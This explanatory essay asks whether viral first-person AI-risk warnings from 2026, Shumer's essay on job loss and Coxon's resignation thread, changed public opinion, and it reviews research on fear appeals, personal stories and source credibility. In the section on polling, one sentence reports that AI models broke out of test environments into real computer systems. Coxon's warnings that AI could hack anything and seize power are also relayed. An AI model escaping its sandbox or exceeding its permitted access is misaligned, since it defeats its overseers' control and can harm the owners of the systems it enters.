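# Do alarmed first-person essays change public attitudes toward AI risk?

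## The essays, and what it would mean for them to change minds

In an alarmed first-person essay, a named author warns of a grave danger based on what they have seen or done. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have written several since 2023. Some warn that the technology will take most office jobs, others that it could kill everyone. Two from 2026 spread unusually far. In February Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, published a long essay warning that AI was about to take people's jobs. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with seven short posts about the danger AI poses to human life. Both appeared on the social network X, which counted more than 80 million views for Shumer's essay and 169 million for the first of Coxon's posts.

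People may conclude from numbers this large that the public must have changed its mind. Social scientists can test that conclusion with methods such as controlled trials of frightening messages and polls that repeat a question over the years. But these methods measure different things, and "changing minds" can have at least half a dozen meanings.

### What sets these texts apart

The essay has to warn of a grave danger, which excludes complaints about a chatbot's manners. The author has to sign it, and part of the argument has to rest on the author's personal experience, so a reader who distrusts the author has a reason to distrust the warning too. The essay also has to spread quickly, which depends on readers, because there is little reason to ask how an essay affected public opinion if few people saw it.

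Open letters, by contrast, get their force from how many people sign and how much the signers know, and no signer has to tell a story. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed one asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). A research report, at least in principle, contains evidence that readers can check regardless of who wrote it. In a news story, a reporter relays the witness's account and usually also interviews someone who disagrees.

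Some warnings only partly fit the category of alarmed first-person essays. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks, but he did so in an interview with The New York Times, so the public met his warning as news. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in February 2026 and explained why in a signed opinion piece, which SFist (2026) described that week. The piece is first-person testimony, but Hitzig's main worry was advertising inside ChatGPT, a danger of a different order from the one Coxon described.

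### Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening"

Shumer put the essay on his own website on Monday 9 February 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*, but SFist reports that it went live on X on Tuesday morning. This explains why some writers give the 9th and others the 10th. The title was "Something Big Is Happening", though New York magazine and Business Insider printed it as "Something Big Is Coming". Fortune ran a shortened version on 11 February under its own headline.

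Shumer begins in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric. Three weeks later the world had changed. In the Fortune version, Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, tells readers that AI has reached the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. It is a clever opening, because it turns the reader's disbelief into a sign that the warning is early. (Most things that seem overblown in February still seem overblown in March.)

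Shumer's evidence comes mainly from his own working week. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he writes. He describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to find it finished. The AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and fixed problems. He argues that what happened to programmers is about to happen in law, finance, medicine, accounting and all other work done on a screen. He also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The argument is weakest in its step from programming to all other office work, which several critics challenged, including Kahn (2026) in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*.

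Shumer then gives readers a long stretch of advice, all of it about their private lives. He tells them to pay $20 a month for a good AI model and give it real work, save money and be careful about debt, lean towards work that needs physical presence or a licence, and rethink what they tell their children about careers. Above all, he wants them to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI for six months. He doesn't name any law to support or company to press. He also says that he has almost no influence over what is coming, and that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies control it.

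Shumer's essay was longer on X than in Fortune. The X version had a section on wider dangers, including AI that could help make biological weapons and "surveillance states that can never be dismantled", a phrase that SFist quotes. Fortune's version has no such section and is almost purely about jobs. Shumer also originally wrote that he expected change even sooner than the one to five years insiders were giving, a line Kahn quotes. In Fortune this became a vaguer promise of more disruption soon. Anyone who tests the essay on readers therefore has to say which version they used.

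Critics noticed signs of AI in the essay's prose, and Shumer agreed that they were there. He told New York magazine, in an interview partly preserved in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), that he had fed an AI model articles he admired, explained where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him with dozens of questions. The first round alone took more than an hour. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), a summary of another interview, adds that the model was Anthropic's Claude, and that Shumer wrote the first draft himself before going back to it for criticism and wording. So the essay describes Shumer's own experience, but Claude may have written some of the sentences. This could matter a good deal in a kind of writing that depends on trust in a witness, although Shumer took the huge readership as proof that the method worked.

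He said he wrote the essay for his parents after failing to explain over Super Bowl weekend what had alarmed him about the newest models. He thought existing writing on the subject was "written for nerds by nerds".

### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon's thread is about 340 words long, compared with Shumer's 5,000. He posted it on the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time. Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He opened by announcing his resignation and accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

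Coxon expands on the accusation in the later posts, writing that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the people building them "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His explanation for why they build it anyway differs by company. He says many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, while those at Anthropic fully understand them but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it first.

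Coxon knows more than an outsider chiefly because he hears what his colleagues say in private. Executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, he writes, but he hears the same people "express fear privately". He reports no particular accident or cover-up. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what pressure would do later. His testimony gives readers good reason to believe that the people building AI are afraid. To believe that AI may well kill everyone, readers also have to trust those people's judgment. Within hours, several colleagues, including the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, vouched for his account of the fear, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

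Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, passes on a report that he joined only in July, which does not fit with that. The thread mentions three years of research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Fortune's headline for the Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *'Gambling with our lives'*, changed this to three years at Anthropic alone. By Coxon's own account, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns a stake in OpenAI. He brought up the shares himself to answer the suspicion that talk of doom is a way of advertising the product.

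Coxon asks for less in the thread than its tone suggests. He is hopeful that American AI companies can agree to slow down together, and adds that preventing a global race "may require" costly steps "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His only direct appeal is to researchers inside the companies, whom he urges to call for different conditions. Readers outside the industry, such as a nurse or an accountant, finish all seven posts very afraid and with nothing in particular to do about it. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, wrote on 10 September that such posts leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

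The thread did not spread entirely by chance. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within a quarter of an hour, according to paddo, who sees nothing odd in this, since anyone leaving a company with a message would arrange press coverage beforehand. Television coverage followed, including an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), in which Coxon said that AI development did not look very different from science fiction films.

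### What a view counts

Shumer's essay had 39.7 million views on 10 February, according to SeanZoR (2026), *Something Big Is Happening*, a paraphrase posted online by an anonymous reader. It had 73 million by the Thursday morning, according to the New York magazine interview, and more than 80 million on the 18th, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Most of the attention came in two or three days. Coxon's first post rose faster. It had 115 million views when Axios spoke to him on 9 September, and 169 million on the 13th, by paddo's count. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic the day before Shumer's essay reached X.

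These figures count views, which may involve little or no reading. Under X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post adds to its total, whether in search, on a profile or in the main feed. Someone who sees it on both a laptop and a phone adds two views, and authors add views by looking at their own posts. X states no minimum reading time.

Writers covering both episodes repeatedly counted views as people. Kahn's article gives 55 million views in the text but "more than 50 million people" in the photo caption. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* divides views by users and concludes that more than a third of the platform had viewed the essay. Huamani writes that Coxon's posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight".

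X counts views of each post separately, and Coxon's 169 million views are for the first of seven posts. That post contains the resignation and the phrase about gambling with our lives. The claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is in the third post, so the 169 million figure doesn't show how many people read it. Similarly, views of Shumer's post in a feed don't show how many people read the 5,000 words behind it. If the average viewer saw his post three times and one viewer in ten read to the end, 80 million views would mean fewer than 3 million readers. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, and the public view count provides no basis for better ones.

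The count also leaves out people who saw the post embedded on another website, read the essay on Shumer's own site or in Fortune, or got the gist from a relative. Shumer said that friends far from the technology business told him the essay was going around their offices. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes X as a platform that has stayed relevant by becoming more niche, where people who make AI news argue about it before the rest of the media cover it. Many of the views on X must therefore have come from people who already had opinions about AI.

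### From awareness to action

Suppose somebody does read one of these texts properly. Their mind can change in several ways, and pollsters measure them with different questions.

| Step | What changes | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The reader knows that the warning exists | Have you heard that some AI researchers think AI could cause human extinction? |
| Concern | The reader worries more | How concerned are you about AI? |
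| Estimated likelihood | The reader thinks the disaster more probable | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next ten years? |
| Salience | AI ranks higher among the things the reader votes or acts on | Which issues matter most to your vote? |
| Policy support | The reader favours a particular measure | Do you support a pause in the development of more powerful AI? |
| Action | The reader does something | Have you contacted a politician about AI in the past year? |

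The steps are listed in this order only for convenience. A person can support strict rules for AI companies because of data centres' effect on electricity bills, without thinking about extinction. Still, the early steps are easier than the later ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that "millions discovered" that leading researchers put odds on human extinction. That is a change in awareness, and it doesn't show how many of those millions believed the odds.

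An essay can frighten readers without convincing them that its forecast is likely. Haley Nahman, who writes a newsletter, read Shumer's essay in bed, "my chest tightening as I went". Yet Nahman's *The "world" according to AI pushers* calls the post alarmist and puts the word "essay" in quotation marks. A pollster might have recorded a jump in Nahman's concern that night, but if asked a week later whether Shumer was right, Nahman would probably have said no. Shumer himself argued that even a 20% chance of his forecast coming true was enough for people to deserve a warning, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. Someone could accept that argument and worry a great deal while still thinking the disaster will probably not happen.

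Action needs the most care, because the two authors want readers to do different things. A reader who takes Shumer's advice buys a subscription and practises for an hour a day. That is an effect, perhaps a large one, but it would not show up in answers to questions about regulation.

### One reader

Discussions of viral essays tend to conflate how an essay affects the people who read it with how the whole episode, including the headlines, interviews, rebuttals and jokes, affects a country.

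The best way to test whether an essay changes its readers' attitudes is a survey experiment. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 adults and randomly assign each person either to read the essay or to join a control group, which reads something unrelated or nothing. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read an essay about AI doom differ from people who scroll past it, so a survey that simply compared readers with non-readers would mostly find differences that existed beforehand. Randomly assigned groups are alike on average in age, politics, anxiety and everything else, so any later difference in their attitudes, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the essay.

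Suppose that 36% of the control group and 39% of the essay group call themselves very concerned. The difference is 3 percentage points, or a rise of about 8% relative to the control group, and newspapers sometimes choose the more striking figure. Other studies measure concern with a score, for instance from 0 to 100, and their scales differ. To compare results, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If concern averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, about two thirds of people typically score between 35 and 85. An essay that raises the average by 5 points raises it by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past roughly 8 in every 100 people.

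Chance can also produce a gap, since one group may happen to contain more worried people. The margin of error is how far chance alone is likely to move a result. It is usually set so that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within that distance of the truth. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin on the difference between 36% and 39% is about 4 points, so a gap of 3 could easily be chance. With 5,000 in each, the margin is about 2 points, and the gap is probably real. The margin doesn't account for a badly worded question or unrepresentative volunteers.

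Most people forget most of what they read, and its persuasive effect fades as they forget, which researchers call decay. If an essay raises concern by 5 points on the day people read it and by 2 points a month later, 60% of the effect has decayed. Researchers can detect this only by surveying the same people again. A survey taken right after the reading will measure the effect at its strongest.

### A whole public

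Researchers can't randomly assign an entire country to read an essay or not, so evidence on the second question comes mostly from polls. The most useful are tracker questions, which pollsters ask repeatedly in the same words. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a change between two such polls has to exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance.

That sets a high bar for an essay. Suppose an essay makes 5 more of every hundred readers very concerned, a decent result for a single text, and one adult in ten reads it. The share of all adults who are very concerned then rises by half a percentage point. A pollster would need to survey more than 75,000 people before the essay and as many again after it to distinguish that rise from chance. Essays could therefore be changing readers' minds regularly without polls showing it.

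The publicity around an essay can also change attitudes in ways the text alone would not. Most people who heard about Coxon heard from a broadcaster, a politician or a friend, each of whom added something. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an "availability cascade" from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. This process works equally well for true and false claims. In a related process, the information cascade, people reasonably copy a crowd because it seems to know more than they do. Either process could shift public attitudes a long way even if few people had read the essay, and a trial in which strangers read it alone at a screen would not detect either one.

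Polls have the opposite weakness, because they pick up the effects of everything that happened between two dates. Shumer's essay came out during a heavy sell-off in software and finance shares. Evidence that Lichtenberg collects from three polling and tracking organisations suggests that American opinion also turned against new data centres in those months. Coxon's thread came at the end of a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. If answers to a tracker question jumped between January and April, or between June and October, the change would reflect the combined effects of all the events in that period.

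## How frightening messages persuade

Psychologists have run controlled trials of frightening messages since the early 1950s, on tooth decay, smoking, HIV, speeding and dozens of other subjects. They call a message a fear appeal if it tries to persuade people by describing a threat and the harm it will do. Shumer's essay fits this description well. Coxon's thread fits less neatly. *Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter by Worthington, defines a fear appeal as a message that uses fear to get people to take a specific action, and Coxon gives most readers no action to take. Much of the research is about what happens when a message frightens people without giving them anything to do.

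### Controlling the danger or the fear

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published the best-known early trial in 1953. They gave high-school students lectures on dental hygiene that ranged from mild to gruesome, and the students who heard the mildest lecture reported the most change in their dental habits. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions that the two researchers described in anxious audiences: some people stop paying attention, some turn against the speaker, and others forget the message or play down the danger. Janis later argued that persuasion follows an upside-down U, rising as a message gets scarier and falling once it becomes too scary to bear.

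In 1970 Howard Leventhal pointed out that a frightened person has two problems, the danger and the fear, and can deal with either one alone. A woman who finds a lump in her breast can phone a doctor, which deals with the danger, or resolve not to think about it, which deals with the fear. Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, concentrated on how people decide to deal with the danger. In this theory, people weigh how bad the threat is, how exposed they are, whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out, and fear itself plays only a small part.

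Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined the two approaches in the extended parallel process model, now the most widely used theory of fear appeals. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) tries to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. In the model, a person first judges how serious the threat is (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and do nothing.

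If the threat seems serious and close, the person becomes frightened and then asks whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy). If both answers are yes, they set about reducing the danger. If either is no, they can still reduce the fear by avoiding the subject, or by deciding that the danger is exaggerated or that the writer is a crank. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* explains that "people are highly motivated to make scary risks less scary", and that if they can't do so by acting, they do it by denial or emotional distance.

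Suppose a council sends out a leaflet warning that old boilers leak carbon monoxide, which kills people in their sleep, and advising everyone to replace theirs for £3,000. A homeowner with savings buys a new boiler. A tenant who can't replace the boiler may lie awake worrying, then decide that councils always exaggerate. According to Witte, people switch from the first reaction to the second when the perceived threat exceeds the perceived efficacy. So a scarier leaflet might make the homeowner act sooner but push the tenant further into denial. This could also explain the upside-down U, if the audiences in the early trials where fear backfired saw no way to avoid the danger.

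### What the trials found on average

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled roughly a hundred studies and found that stronger fear appeals persuaded more than weaker ones. The strength of the message correlated with people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour at 0.11 to 0.15, equivalent to a difference of between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when combined with high efficacy, meaning that the message presented an effective response people could carry out. Strong fear appeals with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions, as Witte's model predicts.

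*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest collection of experiments on frightening messages, covering 127 articles, 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study randomly assigned some people to a frightening message and others to a milder one, a neutral one or none at all. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended, with a margin of error of about 0.07. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The effect varied between studies far more than chance would produce.

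Messages that told readers the remedy would work, or that they could manage it, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such a statement. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals persuade people even without one, and reported finding no circumstances in which they backfire.

A test for an upside-down U, in which moderate fear persuades most, used the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear. The scariest messages persuaded about as well as the moderate ones (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, in the wrong direction for an upside-down U). The margin of error was nearly 0.3, so a modest penalty or bonus for the scariest messages is still possible. If the result holds for AI, a writer who moves from an alarming claim to an apocalyptic one would gain or lose little persuasiveness.

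Researchers asked people how afraid they were in only 71 of the samples. In those, the message raised fear by one standard deviation, more than three times its average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So a surge of worry just after a viral warning, which many people reported in February and September 2026, is weak evidence that the warning persuaded anyone.

### The dispute over fear without a remedy

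Three Dutch psychologists, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, had reviewed much of the same literature in 2013 and reached a more critical conclusion. They thought a fair test of Witte's theory had to vary threat and efficacy independently and measure what people then did. Only six studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high and had no reliable effect when it was low. Raising efficacy under a high threat changed behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues concluded in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014) that health campaigns should focus on telling people how to cope.

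The two camps agree that efficacy helps but disagree about what fear does without it, partly because they judge whether efficacy is missing in different ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether the message included a statement about the remedy. But readers may already know the remedy, as drivers know how to slow down, so some of the 0.21 effect could come from audiences who already knew how to avoid the danger. The figure also comes from comparing different studies, and those with efficacy statements may have differed in other ways too.

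The camps also count different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues average attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one number. They justify this partly by showing that the three agreed closely in the samples that measured all of them, but only 17 of the 248 did. Peters and colleagues count only behaviour, the hardest of the three to shift. Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared frightened readers with people who had read nothing wherever a study allowed it, so their average includes the effect any message on the subject would have had, frightening or not.

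Individual trials conflict on whether a threat persuades only when the message also raises efficacy, the belief that one can act effectively against the threat. In an experiment with smokers by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, a strong threat raised intentions to quit by 0.81 standard deviations when the message also raised efficacy, and had no effect otherwise. In a much smaller experiment on exercise, with 40 women in each comparison, the threat worked best (1.42) without an efficacy message and failed (−0.11) when the message told women that exercise would be easy to start.

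Kok and colleagues later argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that at least seven published comments followed. It also notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention charity, considers them ineffective.

The six-study test is far cleaner than the collection of 248 samples, though far smaller. Their estimates for a message that offers no remedy are not very far apart, at roughly zero and 0.21 respectively. Neither result supports the popular idea that such messages reliably push people toward the opposite view. Defensive reactions do occur, as Witte and Allen found, but on average they don't outweigh the persuasion.

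### From toothbrushes to superintelligence

Most of this evidence comes from situations unlike reading about AI on X. About four in five of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected concerned health. University students made up 145 of the samples, and the average participant was under 23. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average effect was 0.14, about half the overall figure, though the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. The collection includes a trial on the 1970s energy crisis and one on election campaigns, but only 13 samples fall under the environment or society.

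Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in nearly 80% of the samples. Studies that measured it more than two weeks later found effects at least as large, but they used different messages and audiences, so the comparison can't show whether persuasion by fear fades over time.

Frightening messages have often had disappointing results in studies that measured what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that such messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared health flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and about as many people had a tetanus vaccination either way. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. The messages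 frightened drivers a great deal but had no detectable effect on laboratory measures of their driving.

Hardly any of the studies described the message's supposed author, so Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test whether a trusted source makes fear more persuasive. That is a serious gap for first-person essays, whose persuasiveness depends on the author. The trials also made sure people read the message, whereas most people who saw Shumer's essay in a feed could scroll past it.

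### Scoring the two texts

Witte's four questions can still show how the two texts differ. The scores below are estimates for an office worker, based on the wording, and real readers might give different ones.

| What the reader judges | Shumer | Coxon |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is it? (severity) | High: AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs | Extreme: AI kills everyone |
| Will it happen to me? (susceptibility) | Very high for anyone who works on a screen | Medium: the threat covers everyone, but the thread gives no picture of how it would reach the reader |
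| Would the remedy work? (response efficacy) | Medium: practice and savings buy time | Medium to low: a slowdown could work if enough companies and countries join |
| Could I do it? (self-efficacy) | High: $20 a month and an hour a day | Close to zero for the public, high for AI researchers |

Shumer is very good at making the threat personal. He writes that programmers are "warning you that you're next", whereas the thread refers to "our lives" in general. Researchers can add susceptibility to a message with a few words. In one breast cancer study that Tannenbaum and colleagues describe, the more personal version added "You also run that risk!" to the statistics. The thread also lacks a figure for the risk, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher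 resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

Shumer's essay is weakest on whether its remedy works. "I'm not writing this to make you feel helpless," he says, and the steps he recommends are easy to follow. But he also writes that whatever people retrain for, AI is "improving at that too", and that the advantage of starting early disappears once everyone catches on. By his own account, the advice protects readers mainly by putting them ahead of other people. According to SeanZoR's paraphrase, the version on X also covers AI that its makers can't control, a risk that the recommended hour a day with a chatbot does not address.

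Coxon's thread is a respectable fear appeal for the few thousand researchers at AI companies, whom Coxon urges to speak up, but it gives everyone else only the threat. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) describes a friend, an arts reporter, who asked in a group chat what to do about the coming apocalypse. The friend was asking Witte's efficacy questions, which the thread had not answered. Forlini thinks Coxon could have answered them, for instance by proposing legislation or naming a project that a company could shut down.

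Both camps roughly agree that readers of Shumer's essay should move towards what he recommends, because threat and self-efficacy are both high. But he recommends a daily habit, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21 for actions that people have to keep repeating, compared with 0.43 for one-off actions such as getting vaccinated. More readers will therefore probably buy a subscription than practise for six months.

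These studies predict different effects for Coxon's thread. Based on the averages from Tannenbaum and colleagues, it should make the public more favourable to a slowdown by about 0.2 standard deviations, and perhaps less outside student samples. If Peters and colleagues are right, the fear will have no effect on what people do. If Witte is right, some readers will calm themselves by dismissing the message, for example as publicity for Anthropic. Those readers would be hard to identify in a survey, because someone who denies the danger to escape the fear gives the same answers as someone who considered the argument and found it weak. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he offered no evidence of specific negligence. That is an ordinary objection that doesn't need to be explained by fear.

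### Private advice and collective remedies

Nearly all fear-appeal trials test advice that protects the person who follows it. Someone who stops smoking lowers their own risk of cancer even if nobody else stops. Shumer's advice has the same form. A pause or a treaty on AI is different. A reader can support one by, for example, calling a member of Congress, which takes five minutes, but the call protects nobody unless many others call too, the legislature acts, the companies comply and other countries do something similar. A person can be sure that they can make the call and that a treaty would work, and still reasonably doubt that their call will make any difference.

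Learning to use AI is a remedy that takes months of effort but benefits the learner fairly directly. Calling a politician is a one-off action, the kind that fear appeals promote best, but its benefit depends on strangers. Collective efficacy is psychologists' term for the belief that a group can achieve its aim by acting together. The large meta-analyses of fear appeals barely cover it, because the behaviors they study, such as brushing one's teeth, don't require it.

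Within about 48 hours of Coxon's thread, Lichtenberg reports, a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development, while Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Social media users also urged readers to call their legislators. People who first heard of the thread through the news may therefore have received the threat and a possible remedy together, a different message from the seven posts alone.

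Private advice could reduce support for collective remedies. Someone who follows Shumer's plan has acted to protect their own career, and may feel less need for a law that would protect everyone else's. But spending an hour a day with a capable AI model could also convince them that the threat is real. The fear-appeal trials can't settle this, because researchers rarely ask people who have taken the recommended precaution what they think the government should do.

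Researchers could test the rest of the dispute fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read nothing, Coxon's thread, or the thread with an added paragraph that named a bill and explained how to support it, then questioning everyone again a month later. With about 800 people in each group at the end, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.14 standard deviations, the average effect in general-population samples. Experimenters have already used both fear and hope in messages about AI, and climate researchers have studied for years whether gloom discourages action.

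## Experiments with personal stories and opinion articles

Fear-appeal trials rarely named a message's author, so they can't show what a firsthand account adds to a warning. Two other lines of research are more relevant to first-person essays. Communication researchers have tested whether personal stories persuade better than plain arguments. Political scientists have given people real newspaper opinion pieces and surveyed them again a month later. Most of this work concerns health, climate and economic policy, and experiments with texts about AI risk are newer.

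### Stories against arguments

When people notice that someone is trying to change their mind, they usually start arguing back. For example, a smoker who reads five reasons to quit remembers a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. If the smoker instead reads about a woman's last months with lung cancer, they may be too absorbed in her story to think of the grandfather. Researchers call this absorption transportation, and they call a story's effect on opinions narrative persuasion.

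Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments on thousands of people who read or watched a story. Exposure to a story correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19), intentions (0.17) and behaviour (0.23) that matched it, though the behaviour figure comes from fewer than a thousand people. These correlations are equivalent to differences of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations, somewhat above the 0.29 average for fear appeals.

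Some of the comparison groups saw no message on the subject, so these figures include the effect of any facts the story contained. To isolate what the story form adds, researchers have to make the same case to the comparison group in a plain argument, and the advantage then shrinks considerably. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies and found a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations.

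They also found no reliable effect for printed stories, only for audio and video. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found the opposite pattern in 14 studies. Printed stories were more persuasive than arguments by 0.23 standard deviations and audio-visual stories by 0.08, though the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. So it seems unclear whether being in print makes a personal essay less persuasive.

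Oschatz and Marker found that stories did better than arguments at changing attitudes (0.17) and intentions (0.16) but not beliefs (0.02). In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health trials, statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, and stories influenced intentions more. The two analyses disagree about attitudes, but neither found that stories had an advantage in changing beliefs. First-person essays should therefore be relatively good at getting readers to plan to do something, but no better than a dry report at convincing them that the forecast is probable.

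Neither essay is purely a story. Oschatz and Marker's definition of a story requires scenes, characters, a conflict and a resolution. Shumer's essay has some of these in its opening about February 2020 and in its account of an app built while he was away for four hours, but most of it is argument and advice. Coxon's thread contains one event, the resignation, and no scene. Both writers also state what they want people to believe, which invites readers to argue back, a reaction that stories are supposed to prevent.

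### An angler on the radio

Gustafson, Ballew and colleagues tested something closer to a short first-person warning in *Personal Stories Can Change Climate Change Beliefs and Attitudes* (2020). They used a real 90-second radio piece in which Richard Mode, an older hunter and angler from North Carolina, describes his sadness as climate change damages the places where he hunts and fishes. The participants in the first experiment were all American conservatives, the group least inclined to worry about climate change. After exclusions, 167 people heard Mode and 195 sorted words instead.

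On a scale combining ten questions about global warming, the listeners ended up about 0.12 standard deviations more concerned than the word-sorters. The effect was modest, but the radio segment lasted only a minute and a half and the audience was unsympathetic.

Among the individual questions, listeners' belief that global warming would harm recreational fishing rose most, from 3.78 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Worry rose from 3.42 to 3.62, and the priority they wanted the government to give the issue rose from 3.46 to 3.66. Their view of the harm to future generations hardly moved (4.38 against 4.42), and the rise in their belief that humans cause the warming could have been chance. So people mainly believed Mode about things Mode had seen. If the essays work the same way, Shumer's readers should change their minds more about programming than about law or medicine, and Coxon's should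 become surer that AI researchers are afraid, but not nearly as sure that the researchers are right.

A second experiment, with 581 conservatives and moderates in six southeastern states, compared the climate story with a radio piece about the speed of cheetahs. The climate story again shifted opinion, and listeners' worry and compassion statistically accounted for the shift. This is consistent with emotion causing the change, but the researchers only controlled which story people heard, so the experiment doesn't establish that.

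Gustafson and colleagues asked their questions within minutes, so they can't say whether any effect lasted. They also dropped people who failed a comprehension check or didn't listen to the end, and in the second experiment such exclusions removed more than a third of the participants. People who stop listening to a climate story are probably harder to persuade than those who finish it, so the remaining participants may have been easier to persuade than conservatives in general.

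Mode's subject is a problem no angler can fix alone, which makes the study more relevant to AI than most health trials are. Polletta and Redman (2020), in *When do stories change our minds?*, reviewed research on personal stories about problems like this, which require government action, and described the findings as conflicting.

In 2021 the psychologists Emily Kubin, Curtis Puryear, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray published 15 studies of a different outcome. They asked whether people respect a political opponent more when the opponent argues from personal experience or from facts. Personal experience earned more respect, especially the experience of being harmed, largely because it made the opponent seem more rational. But a sceptic who reads Coxon's thread could come to respect Coxon as a sensible person in an alarming job and still think that AI will kill nobody, in which case a poll about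 concern would record no change.

### Testifying against one's own interest

Coxon and Shumer both work, or worked, in the industry they warn about. Since at least 1966, psychologists have studied how much this kind of position helps a speaker persuade people. That year, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when arguing for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for stronger ones.

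Listeners seem to consider why a person is making an argument. They learn nothing new when a criminal argues for weak courts, because he might want them for his own benefit. But he has no selfish reason to want strong courts, so if he argues for them, listeners conclude that something about the courts must have convinced him.

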